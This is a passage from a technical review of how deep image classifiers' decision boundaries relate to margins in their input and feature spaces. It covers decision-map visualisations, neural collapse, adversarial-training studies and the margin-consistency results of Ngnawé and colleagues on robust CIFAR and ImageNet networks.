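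It then trains an autoencoder made of two small networks. The encoder turns the 512 features into two coordinates, and the decoder turns two coordinates back into 512 features. The training loss is low if each image keeps its nearest neighbours, including its nearest boundary points, and the decoder reproduces the original features accurately. Features that strongly affect the two highest scores count for more. Finally, the tool decodes each position in the plot into 512 features, applies the classifier's linear head and colours the position by the highest-scoring class. Positions where the top two scores nearly tie are white.

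Plots drawn at several stages of training show how the regions change. Yang and colleagues followed one network through adversarial training as its accuracy on adversarial images rose from 51.3% to 68.8% and its ordinary accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The plots show a cat image from the test set surrounded by adversarial images whose correct label is "dog". Training gradually moved those images into the dog region, and the cat image moved there too. This is a plausible explanation of how gaining robustness can reduce accuracy, though it is based on only one test image.

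In the comparison, t-SNE was the best at preserving ordinary neighbours among the training images, but it was worse than DeepVisualInsight at preserving the nearest boundary points. The boundary measure counts how many of an image's nearest boundary points are still its nearest in the plot. It ignores how far away those points are, so a reader couldn't measure feature margins from the plot even if it scored perfectly. Each boundary point is also a blend of two photographs and may be much further from either one than an adversarial image would be.

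*DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) starts from the images themselves. One of its examples is a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. When UMAP used ordinary pixel distances, an image's five nearest neighbours in the plot correctly predicted the network's label for it only 18.3% of the time. DeepView's own distance also counts how much the network's output changes along the straight line between two images, and this raised the figure to 96.3%. The improvement is partly built in, since the distances depend partly on the network's output. *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues, 2019) criticises an earlier method of this kind as risky because the plot no longer shows the actual data space.

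The background colour at an image's position matched the network's label for 99.5% of the images used to build the plot, but for only 83.3% of held-out images. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the projection can't have an exact inverse.

Their plot includes an adversarial image of a ship that the network labels "car". It sits in a small pocket of the car class inside the ship region, and images decoded from the pocket still look like ships. Rodrigues and colleagues warn that a pocket like this may be a real feature of the boundary, where similar images get different labels, or may appear only because the projection put dissimilar images next to each other. We have to check the original space to find out which.

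### What the maps leave out

Wang and Telea (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. These tools convert each position in a flat plot into one point in the original space. Those points form a curved surface, and the plot doesn't show how the classifier behaves anywhere else. The lines between the coloured regions show only where this surface crosses the real boundary.

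They demonstrated this with three measurements of iris flowers, so that they could draw the whole boundary in three dimensions and compare it with the maps. For a decision tree, the region of one class was two separate blocks, but only one of the three mapping tools showed two blocks. On datasets with up to 784 dimensions, the sheets were still almost exactly two-dimensional nearly everywhere. None of these experiments used the last-layer features of a CNN, but a sheet in a 64-dimensional space has the same problem.

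Projection can also merge points that are far apart. Wang and Telea give the example of flattening a sphere onto a plane, which sends pairs of points from opposite sides to the same spot. If only one of two merged images is close to a boundary, the plot can't show the difference. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, also found that positions equally close to an image in the plot can represent points at quite different distances from it in the data.

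Wang and Telea found that the maps still show the general character of a boundary quite well, such as whether it is smooth or jagged.

Telea, who also helped to develop some of these tools, worked with Wang, Dennig and others to try to overcome the limitation. In *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026), they accept that existing methods show only a fixed sheet, and let the user move it. They train a network to summarise, in 16 numbers, the information about each image that the projection loses. A decoder then produces an image from a position in the plot and these 16 numbers. The user chooses a position and a target image, and a slider shifts the 16 numbers at that position towards the target's. Nearby positions shift by smaller amounts, so the sheet bulges towards the target without tearing.

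This partly answers the objection. Two images that land on the same spot can have different sets of 16 numbers, and the user can explore areas that a fixed sheet would miss. But each setting of the slider still shows only one sheet, and the user has to know where to look. Distances in the plot are also still unreliable.

Rodrigues and colleagues separately estimate how far each position on the map is from the boundary in the original space, then add these distances to the map. One of their methods uses adversarial attacks. The plot only displays the estimates. For last-layer features, the distance can be calculated exactly and quickly, so a plot is more useful for finding images worth measuring than for measuring them.

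## The case that the feature space hides how near the boundary is

The case against relying on feature margins is that ordinary training separates the classes very well in feature space but leaves almost every image so close to the boundary that an imperceptible change can push it across. Studies of features late in training show this separation, and measurements on images show how close the boundary is.

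### Fifty directions from one image

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary in image space, without a projection. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image, an optimisation algorithm searched for the shortest change that altered the label. It then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until it had 50 directions. Every change had to keep pixel values within the valid range.

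An ordinary attack finds only one nearby boundary point, which could be the tip of a thin spike. Fifty directions give much more information about the boundary's shape. In feature space, nine flat surfaces separate a cat image from the other classes, one for each rival class. If the boundary in image space also consisted of nine flat surfaces, the search could find at most nine directions, because any further direction at right angles to those would run parallel to every surface. But the search found 50 directions for every image, so the boundary must curve.

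The table shows how many of the 100 images kept their label after moving a given l2 distance in the first or the tenth direction. The counts come from dividing the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report by each network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Length of the change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
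|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the network with ordinary training, a change of length 0.25 altered the label of 98 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. Spread evenly over the image, a change of this length shifts each pixel value by only slightly more than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The changes became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction for this network, and at around the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

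The boundary might still be far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space that the 50 directions span, did the same for smaller sets, and searched along each random direction for the boundary. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, though for a few images it was much larger between the chosen directions than along them. They conclude that, contrary to what some earlier researchers had proposed, adversarial images are not isolated points and do not come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

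These distances come from a search, so the true boundary may be even closer. But the study counted a random direction only if it reached the boundary at a valid image, as at least 40% of directions did for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. In the other directions, the boundary was outside the range of valid images. Fifty dimensions is also a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space.

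On MNIST, the boundary was further away, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. In the ordinary network, even with six directions, about 90% of the random directions met the boundary outside the valid range. The finding that the boundary is close to images in many directions is therefore much stronger for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

### Training matters more than architecture

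Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on two architectures, a 50-layer ResNet and a much larger 70-layer WideResNet, each with and without adversarial training. The two networks without adversarial training had very similar boundary distances. Of the two with it, the larger network had somewhat larger distances, but the difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. We can therefore infer little about a network's input margins from its architecture and ordinary accuracy.

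Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. The principal curvatures at a point on a surface measure how sharply it bends in each of a set of perpendicular directions. They are all zero for a plane and all 1/r for a sphere of radius r. Calculating them requires second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smoother function. They also tested their formula on spheres, where it gave the right answer and two formulas from earlier papers did not. The boundary bent more in the directions the attack had found than in random ones, and the difference between ordinary and adversarial training was clearest in the attack directions.

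The classes nearest to Yousefzadeh's cat image in feature space were mostly other animals, which suggests that nearness to a class reflects similarity of content. Paiton and colleagues counted which classes the 50 directions led to. In the 50-layer ResNet, adversarial training spread these directions more evenly over the other classes for eight of the ten original classes, all except bird and ship. In the WideResNet, it did so for only six. They interpret this as a weaker link between closeness and similarity of meaning, although the changes to the images looked more meaningful. For example, some ships that the robust network labelled as cars had gained wheel-like shapes.

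### Input margins during training

In an earlier study, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found that the boundary moved closer to the images during training. They estimated the average input margin after every pass through the training data (an epoch), using 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. They used DeepFool, which makes a linear estimate of the nearest boundary point, moves the image there, and repeats from the new position until the label changes.

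For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average margin was tiny before training and rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. Training and test images had about the same margins.

Overfitting doesn't explain why the margins shrank, since the test error was also falling. A lack of capacity doesn't explain it either, because the same architecture kept much larger margins when half of every training batch was replaced with adversarial images. On MNIST, adversarial training made the average margin grow slightly, to nearly twice that of ordinary training. Mickisch and colleagues say that ordinary training also reduced the margins on CIFAR-10, but their published graphs cover only the two simpler datasets.

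Once the network labels every training image correctly, further training lowers the loss mainly by widening the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score. If the gradient of this gap grows faster than the gap itself, the average logit margin on the training images can grow while the average input margin shrinks.

### Neural collapse

Late in training, the features take on a highly regular arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks, covering three families of architecture and seven datasets, and studied what happens after the training error reaches zero. They found four tendencies, which they named neural collapse.

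First, the features h(x) of all training images x in class c move towards their mean, μ_c.

Second, the class means become equally far from the overall mean μ_G and equally far from one another. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors μ_c − μ_G approaches −1/(C − 1). No arrangement of equal-length vectors separates them more widely. The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, any two of the vectors are about 96 degrees apart.

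Third, each weight vector w_c in the linear head comes to point in the same direction as μ_c − μ_G, and all the weight vectors come to have the same length.

Fourth, the classifier chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features. This follows from the other properties, as we can see by expanding the squared distance to a class mean:

||h(x) − μ_c||² = ||h(x) − μ_G||² − 2 (h(x) − μ_G) · (μ_c − μ_G) + ||μ_c − μ_G||²

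The first term doesn't depend on the class, and the last is the same for every class because the means are equally far from μ_G. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest product in the middle term. Apart from a positive factor, this product ranks the classes as the logits do.

Kothapalli's (2022) review of the theory, *Neural Collapse*, describes the result as the network separating the classes as much as possible while minimising the differences within each one.

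In a fully collapsed network, every training image has the same feature margin, even though the input margins can differ, so feature margins can't rank the images. Let R be the distance from each class mean to the overall mean. With C classes, any two class means are R√(2C/(C − 1)) apart, and the boundary between them is halfway. Every training image sits at its class mean, so with ten classes it is about 0.75R from each of the nine boundaries between its class and the others. Logit margins can't rank the images either, because the weight vectors are all equally far apart, which makes the logit margin and the feature margin interchangeable.

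Real networks only approach this state, and test images are further from it than training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that an 18-layer ResNet collapses on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. It also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data goes with worse test performance. The feature margins of test images therefore still vary, as they did in Yousefzadeh's study, and could still be informative.

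Much of the theory of neural collapse does not cover changes to an image. Kothapalli explains that a popular approach, the unconstrained features model, treats the last-layer features as variables to be optimized freely, with no connection to the input. Researchers can then derive the regular arrangement, but the model has no map from images to features, and therefore no local stretch or Lipschitz constant.

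### Does collapse make a network more robust?

Papyan and colleagues argued that networks become more robust when training continues after the training error reaches zero. For 100 test images per network, they used DeepFool to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the label, divided its length by the length of the image vector, and averaged the results. This average grew after the training error reached zero. Across their combinations of dataset and architecture, the median increase was 0.0252 and the mean was 0.2452, so a few networks must have improved far more than most.

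This conflicts with the shrinking margins that Mickisch and colleagues found, although both groups used DeepFool on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Timing may explain the difference, since Mickisch and colleagues show the first 40 epochs, while Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 on these datasets and compared only the epochs after training error reached zero. But Mickisch and colleagues also say that margins kept shrinking when they trained for longer, so timing may not explain all of it. The two groups also used different networks and training settings, and neither checked its estimates with a second attack.

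A network can still be easy to attack after its margin grows if the margin was very small to begin with. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on fully trained networks in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained an 18-layer ResNet and a VGG, an older kind of convolutional network without shortcuts, for 400 epochs, and repeated each run three times. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, and others on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet gave similar results.

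Su and colleagues altered the training images in two ways. One was random noise, drawn separately for each pixel value from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255. The other was an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 (an l-infinity norm limit). PGD repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then moves any pixel value that has passed the limit back to it. They used ten steps of 2/255.

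The noise barely affected the collapsed arrangement, and the measurements were so close to those for unaltered images that Su and colleagues left them off the graphs. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, and the attacked images of each original class no longer clustered around a point or formed any regular arrangement.

The difference comes from the direction of the change, since the noise has a typical l2 length of about 1.7, which is also the most that the attack's budget allows. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, a random change of that length typically moves the image only about 0.03 along any particular direction (1.7 divided by the square root of 3,072). If only a small share of directions strongly affects the scores, random noise moves the image very little along them, while an attack can use its whole budget there. Resistance to noise is therefore weak evidence of a large input margin.

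### Where the features go

Su and colleagues then grouped the adversarial images by the class the network assigned to them instead of their true class, and the regularity partly returned. The mean features of the images now labelled "dog", for instance, pointed in almost the same direction from the overall mean as the features of real dogs. The researchers call this cluster leaping. The attack didn't guarantee this, because it was designed only to raise the loss for the true class and didn't target any other class.

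The groups in this experiment differed greatly in size, which makes the measurements harder to interpret. In a second experiment, the attack therefore pushed the images in each class towards the next class, and those in the last class towards the first. It succeeded on every image. The means of the altered images were again at nearly equal angles and close in direction to the original class means, but they were at unequal distances from the overall mean, and the features within each class remained more scattered.

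An adversarial image's features can lie well inside the wrong class's region, which weakens the case for detecting such images by their closeness to the boundary. Suppose an attack gives a cat image features that point in exactly the direction of the dog mean but are only half as long. In a collapsed network, those features are half as far from the cat–dog boundary as an ordinary dog image's, which is still well inside the dog region. An attack that uses its whole budget can go well past the boundary, unlike DeepFool, one of the attacks in Yousefzadeh's study. Su and colleagues measured angles and lengths, not feature margins, so their results make it plausible that adversarial features lie this far from the boundary but don't show how often they do.

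The earlier layers behaved quite differently. At each of several depths, Su and colleagues computed the mean of each class and assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of an ordinary network, adversarial images were about as clustered as unaltered ones, and this method classified about 40% of them correctly, while the full network classified none correctly. The results were similar for training and test images.

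This suggests that a small pixel change grows as it passes through the layers and is largest at the last one. The early-layer classifier may not be robust, though, because the attack was designed to fool the full network. An attacker who knew about it could target it directly, which might lower the 40%. Su and colleagues caution against comparing the 40% directly with the figures for adversarially trained networks.

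### The same arrangement in a robust network

The same researchers also trained networks adversarially until they classified all the training images correctly, both unaltered and under attack. Neural collapse appeared in these networks too. The unaltered images formed the same kind of regular arrangement as in an ordinary network, and the adversarial images formed one that coincided with it but had more scatter.

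So two networks can arrange the features of unaltered training images in nearly the same way, even though under an 8/255 attack one misclassifies all of those images and the other misclassifies none. It would be hard to tell the two networks apart from only the class means and feature margins of the training images. This is the best evidence that features can be well separated even when the decision boundary is close to the images.

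The robust arrangement didn't extend to new images, because the adversarially trained networks had overfitted to the attacks on their training images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the networks were less than 40% accurate under attack, and the features of the attacked images formed no regular arrangement.

Su and colleagues also found robust training without collapse. They used TRADES, a method that trains on each image and its adversarial version together. Its loss is

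(loss on the unaltered image) + β × (difference between the probabilities for the unaltered and the altered image)

The first part rewards accuracy. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the classifier gives both versions of the image the same probabilities for every class. The attack used in training looks for a change that maximizes this divergence. The number β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy, and Su and colleagues set it to 6.

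Training drove both parts of the loss towards zero, but the features didn't collapse. By the paper's measures, they were about ten times further from collapse than after adversarial training, and the class means didn't approach the regular arrangement. Neural collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness, and the ordinary networks show that it isn't sufficient either.

### Separating the features on purpose

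If well-separated features made a network robust, forcing them further apart should help. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tried this in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*. They assigned each class its own block of features and added a penalty to the training loss for activity outside that block. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the penalty is the average squared activation of the rest.

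They prove that if the features are strictly confined to their blocks and the head's weights match them, no change to the features smaller than a certain size can alter the label. The size is the smallest value, over the rival classes k, of

(w_y · h(x)) / ||w_y − w_k||

where y is the correct class. Samanta and colleagues call this certified robustness, but it is the feature margin under these conditions. Turning it into a guarantee for images would require a Lipschitz constant for the feature map, and they do not provide one.

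Samanta and colleagues tested their method on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It improved accuracy under random noise and under an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, but under PGD with 20 steps it was about as accurate as ordinary training. The penalty had separated the classes as intended, and this helped against the weaker disturbances, but Samanta and colleagues accept that it doesn't change the network's local shape enough to resist stronger attacks like PGD.

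Attacks on features give some further support to the idea that the weakness arises in the mapping from pixels to features. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia, 2023) studied networks split between a phone and a server, where an attacker could alter the compressed features in transit. Across six architectures and ten attacks, altering the features succeeded 57% less often on average than altering the image. But this comparison assumes that the same amount of distortion is comparable in both spaces, which is doubtful because features can be rescaled without changing any prediction. The compressed features may also come from a layer before the last.

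### Similar images with different features, and different images with similar features

Two older findings show how badly distances in the two spaces can disagree. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source photograph and a guide photograph of something else, then looked for a small change to the source that would give it the guide's features:

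minimise ||h(x) − h(guide)||² while keeping every pixel value of x close to the source's

The altered photograph looked almost exactly like the source, but its features were very similar to the guide's. The same method also matched features at intermediate layers. If the guide is far from every boundary in feature space, the altered photograph is too, so a detector that looks for small feature margins would miss it.

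Later, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) showed that this depends on how the network is trained. In adversarially trained networks, changing an image to match another image's features usually made it look like the other image, but in ordinary networks it still looked like the starting image.

A network can also have the opposite problem and give the same class scores to images that look different. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used an invertible network, whose output contains the class scores and enough other numbers to reconstruct the image exactly. They combined the scores of one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same scores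 as the first. They attributed this to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to identify the class but not for using all of it, and proposed a loss that encourages it to use more.

This second finding is less relevant to the input margin, which depends only on the nearest label change. But it means a large margin isn't always good, because training a network to ignore all changes of a given size can make it ignore some that alter what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) followed it up in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes to MNIST digits that led people to see a different digit while robust networks kept the original label. Some of these changes were within the radius where a certificate guaranteed that the network's label would stay the same.

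### The defenders' reply

Someone who wants to use features for diagnosis can accept most of these results and reply that they mainly concern networks trained without regard to robustness. For such networks, there is often little to diagnose. In the ordinary network that Paiton and colleagues measured, a change of length 0.5 was enough to alter the label of all 100 images, so there is no need to rank the images by their vulnerability to changes of that size.

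In the adversarially trained network, the same change altered the labels of 28 images but not the other 72, so a way to tell the two groups apart would be useful. Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest that such networks have features that follow the visible content of an image more closely. Ngnawé and colleagues found that many of these networks come close to margin consistency.

However, this reply requires us to know how a network was trained, or to attack a sample of its images, before relying on its feature margins, because the arrangement of the training images can't show whether the network is fragile or robust.

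## The case that it depends on how the network was trained

Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the logit margin distinguishes vulnerable images from safe ones in networks trained to be robust. It worked well in almost all of them but much worse in two, both trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins.

### Margin consistency and Kendall's rank correlation

A network is margin consistent if, for every pair of images x1 and x2,

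d_in(x1) ≤ d_in(x2) exactly when d_out(x1) ≤ d_out(x2)

where d_in is the input margin and d_out is the logit margin. Only the order matters, so the two margins can be on completely different scales.

No trained network is likely to satisfy this for every pair. To measure how close a network comes, Ngnawé and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. It goes through all pairs of images and checks whether the two margins put them in the same order:

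τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

The result is 1 if every pair agrees, −1 if every pair disagrees, and about 0 if the margins are unrelated. Here are four invented images:

| Image | Input margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/255 | 0.5 |
| B | 5/255 | 2.0 |
| C | 9/255 | 1.2 |
| D | 14/255 | 3.1 |

Four images make six pairs. B is closer to the boundary than C in image space but has the larger logit margin, so that pair is ordered differently by the two measures. The other five pairs are ordered the same way, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means the logit margin orders nine pairs in ten correctly.

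### A threshold for every budget

The obvious way to find vulnerable images with the logit margin is to choose a threshold λ and flag every image whose margin is λ or less. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a network is margin consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget, there is a threshold that flags all the vulnerable images and no others.

For the first half, given any set of images and any budget, let λ be the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin. Every vulnerable image has an input margin no larger than this one's, so by margin consistency its logit margin is at most λ, and the rule flags it. Every safe image has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ, and the rule does not flag it.

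The second half follows from a single reversed pair, such as B and C. With a budget of 8/255, B is vulnerable and C is safe. A threshold that flags B must be at least 2.0, but any such threshold also flags C, whose logit margin is only 1.2. (The proof passes over pairs with exactly equal input margins. They can break the definition without spoiling any threshold, but this makes no practical difference.)

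The reversed pair in the example matters only for budgets between its two input margins. With a budget of 4/255, only A is vulnerable, and a threshold of 1 separates it from the other images. With a budget of 10/255, only D is safe, and a threshold of 2.5 separates it from the others. A network can therefore reverse many pairs and still separate vulnerable from safe images quite well, provided the images in each pair are at similar distances from the boundary.

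The theorem doesn't give the value of λ, which depends on the network as well as the budget. For an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the threshold needed to catch 95% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images was 1.20 in one network and 11.04 in another. A logit margin of 5 would therefore suggest that an image is robust in the first network but vulnerable in the second. Finding the threshold for each network requires attacking a sample of images.

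### Thirty-two robust networks

The main experiments cover 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. Most come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard and collection of robust classifiers. Ngnawé and colleagues trained five more themselves, all 18-layer ResNets. Three of the 32 are vision transformers rather than CNNs, but they also end in a linear head.

To estimate the input margins, Ngnawé and colleagues ran the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack on all 10,000 test images of each dataset. They set no limit on how much the attack could change an image, so they obtained an estimate for safe images as well as vulnerable ones. Like DeepFool, FAB repeatedly moves the image to a linear estimate of the boundary. FAB is also biased towards the original image, which keeps the final point close to it, as Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics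 for Adversarial Robustness*.

They checked the estimates against AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. A network's robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 should equal the share of images that it labels correctly and that have an input margin above 8/255. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 for the CIFAR-100 networks. This is good evidence that the estimates are about right near 8/255, but it doesn't test them at other distances.

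The table gives selected results, from best to worst. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen safe one, at a budget of 8/255. Guessing would give 50%.

| Network | Dataset | τ | AUROC (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA11 | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98.0 | 61.5 | 28.9 |
| RI1 | CIFAR-100 | 0.83 | 96.6 | 53.8 | 19.0 |
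| AD10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 97.9 | 80.2 | 51.1 |
| RE80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 97.3 | 87.3 | 60.7 |
| MD0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 95.4 | 81.9 | 36.9 |
| CU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 96.9 | 92.2 | 67.7 |
| MR0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 93.0 | 79.7 | 39.1 |
| XU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.3 | 93.7 | 63.9 |
| DI0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.5 | 84.4 | 41.4 |

Every network except XU80 and DI0 had a τ between 0.68 and 0.85, which means that the logit margin ordered between 84% and 93% of pairs correctly. The AUROC was higher than this in all of them, as expected if most of the mistakes involve images with similar input margins. The logit margin ordered about 72% of pairs correctly for XU80 and only 64% for DI0.

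Agreement between the margins doesn't depend on how robust the network is. RI1 has the lowest robust accuracy of the 32 networks in the study and one of the highest correlations, while XU80 is among the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks and has the second-lowest correlation. A high τ therefore means only that the network's vulnerable images are easy to pick out, not that the network is robust.

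Architecture doesn't explain the differences well either. XU80 is a 28-layer WideResNet, but the five other CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture had correlations between 0.73 and 0.78. The cleanest comparison is among the five ResNets that Ngnawé and colleagues trained themselves, using the same architecture and training set-up but different robust training methods. These networks had correlations between 0.68 and 0.77. The choice among common methods therefore makes some difference, but far less than whatever made XU80 and DI0 differ from the other networks.

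### Other margins, norms and datasets

The logit margin only approximates the feature margin, so Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the analysis for most of the networks with exact feature margins. The correlations barely changed. AD10's went from 0.82 to 0.84, XU80's from 0.43 to 0.45 and DI0's from 0.28 to 0.32. Unequal distances between weight vectors can't be the main reason for the two failures, because the correlations are almost as low with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space.

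The results also hold in the l2 norm. Ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for l2 robustness had correlations between 0.66 and 0.80, and the AUROC at a budget of 0.5 was above 95% for all ten.

On ImageNet, which has much larger images and 1,000 classes, five networks had correlations between 0.63 and 0.78 for l-infinity changes. A vision transformer with convolutional early layers had the lowest correlation, and the four ResNets were all at 0.73 or above. These estimates use only 1,000 images and a budget of 4/255, but they make it unlikely that margin consistency is limited to small images.

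### Two methods that enlarge input margins

DI0 was trained with the method that Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) introduced in *MMA Training*. Ngnawé and colleagues credit it to Ding and colleagues in their text but to Wu and colleagues in their main table of results. The text is right, because RobustBench lists a 28-layer WideResNet with the same ordinary and robust accuracies as DI0, 84.36% and 41.44%, under the *MMA Training* method. XU80 was trained with DyART, the method of Xu and colleagues, using 10 million additional generated images.

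Both methods respond to a weakness of adversarial training, which attacks every training image with the same budget. Ding and colleagues proved that if the budget is larger than an image's input margin, lowering the loss at that budget raises only an upper bound on the margin, so the margin itself may shrink. Xu and colleagues showed that such shrinking is common. They took two partly trained 18-layer ResNets, one trained normally and the other adversarially, and applied a single step of adversarial training to each. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the vulnerable images in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step used those same images.

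MMA training instead looks for the smallest change that alters each image's label, then lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away. It stops doing this for an image once its margin reaches a chosen maximum. DyART assigns a cost to each input margin R below a limit:

c(R) = exp(−αR) / α

The cost rises more and more steeply as the margin shrinks, so training concentrates on the most vulnerable images. To reduce the cost, the training algorithm has to know how it depends on the network's weights θ. Let φ be the lead of the correct class over its best rival, and let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the image. Xu and colleagues derived the formula

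gradient of c(R) = [ c′(R) / ||∇_x φ(x̂)|| ] · ∇_θ φ(x̂)

Here ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the pixels and ∇_θ the gradient with respect to the weights. Training uses a smoothed version of φ, for which the nearest boundary point takes less computation to find. Both methods also include an ordinary classification loss. *Does simple trump complex?*, a 2025 comparison of margin-maximising methods, calls this combination a hybrid loss.

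Surprisingly, the two networks whose logit margins predict input margins worst were both produced by training that targets input margins directly. Ngnawé and colleagues don't explain this, and nobody else seems to have done so.

The formula suggests a possible reason. Everything in it apart from R depends on the network at x̂, where the lead is zero by definition, and not at the image. The penalty is therefore the same whether the lead falls from 2 to zero on the way to the boundary or from 10 to zero over the same distance. The ordinary loss falls as the lead grows at every image, regardless of the input margin. Combining the two therefore doesn't directly tie the size of the lead to the distance. Standard adversarial training lowers the loss at a fixed distance from every image, so it depends on how much of the lead remains there, which links the two margins more closely.

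This explanation can't be complete. One of the ten l2 networks has the same architecture as DI0 and, judging by its label, comes from the same method. Its correlation of 0.66 is the lowest of the ten, but far above DI0's 0.28. A good explanation would have to account for why the method lowers the correlation so much more in the l-infinity norm.

Ding and colleagues found that training with the margin term alone made the loss very flat around the images, which made it hard for their attack to find the nearest boundary points. They added the ordinary loss to make the loss steeper there, and this mostly worked. If some flatness remained in DI0, FAB's measurements of its input margins might also be inaccurate, in which case part of the low correlation would be measurement error. A second, independent attack on DI0 could test this.

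Xu and colleagues warned that a larger logit margin doesn't necessarily mean a larger input margin, and their own network is one of the clearest examples. They were objecting to some earlier training methods that gave extra weight to images with small logit margins, on the assumption that these were the vulnerable ones.

### Learning a better score from the same features

The failures of XU80 and DI0 could mean that their features contain little information about input margins, or that the features contain this information but the logit margin does not reflect it. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this by training a small extra network to predict the input margin from the features, leaving the original classifier unchanged. The extra network has five layers of 512 neurons and returns a number between 0 and 1, which they call a pseudo-margin. They estimated input margins by running the attack on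 5,000 training images, kept 1,000 for validation, and trained the extra network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the estimated margin.

| Network | Score | τ | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5 |
| DI0 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5 |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3 |
| XU80 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7 |

The features of these networks therefore contain much of the missing information about the distance to the boundary, and the logit margin discards a good deal of it. This counts against the strongest version of the view that features hide the boundary, at least for robust networks. It doesn't support the feature margin, though, because the pseudo-margin is a curved function that must be fitted to the results of several thousand attacks, not a distance to any boundary in feature space.

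Even then, the pseudo-margins ranked images less accurately than the plain logit margin did in any of the other 30 networks. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra network learning each class's typical input margin. This could work fairly well because robust networks usually protect some classes better than others, and the features reveal the class. To rule this out, we would need the pseudo-margin's correlation within each class. Ngnawé and colleagues calculated such correlations for the logit margin. In a strongly margin-consistent network, τ was high within every class, so the overall correlation didn't come only from differences between easy and hard classes. In a weakly consistent network, τ varied a lot from class to class.

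### Does the feature map preserve distances?

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the feature map scales distances near every image by the same factor. Every input margin would then be the same multiple of its feature margin.

To test this, they measured the feature-space distance ||h(x) − h(x')|| between each test image x and the boundary image x' that the attack had found for it. If the hypothesis is right, this distance should increase with both the input margin and the logit margin. In the 17 CIFAR-10 networks with strong margin consistency, its rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.83 with the input margin and between 0.69 and 0.82 with the logit margin.

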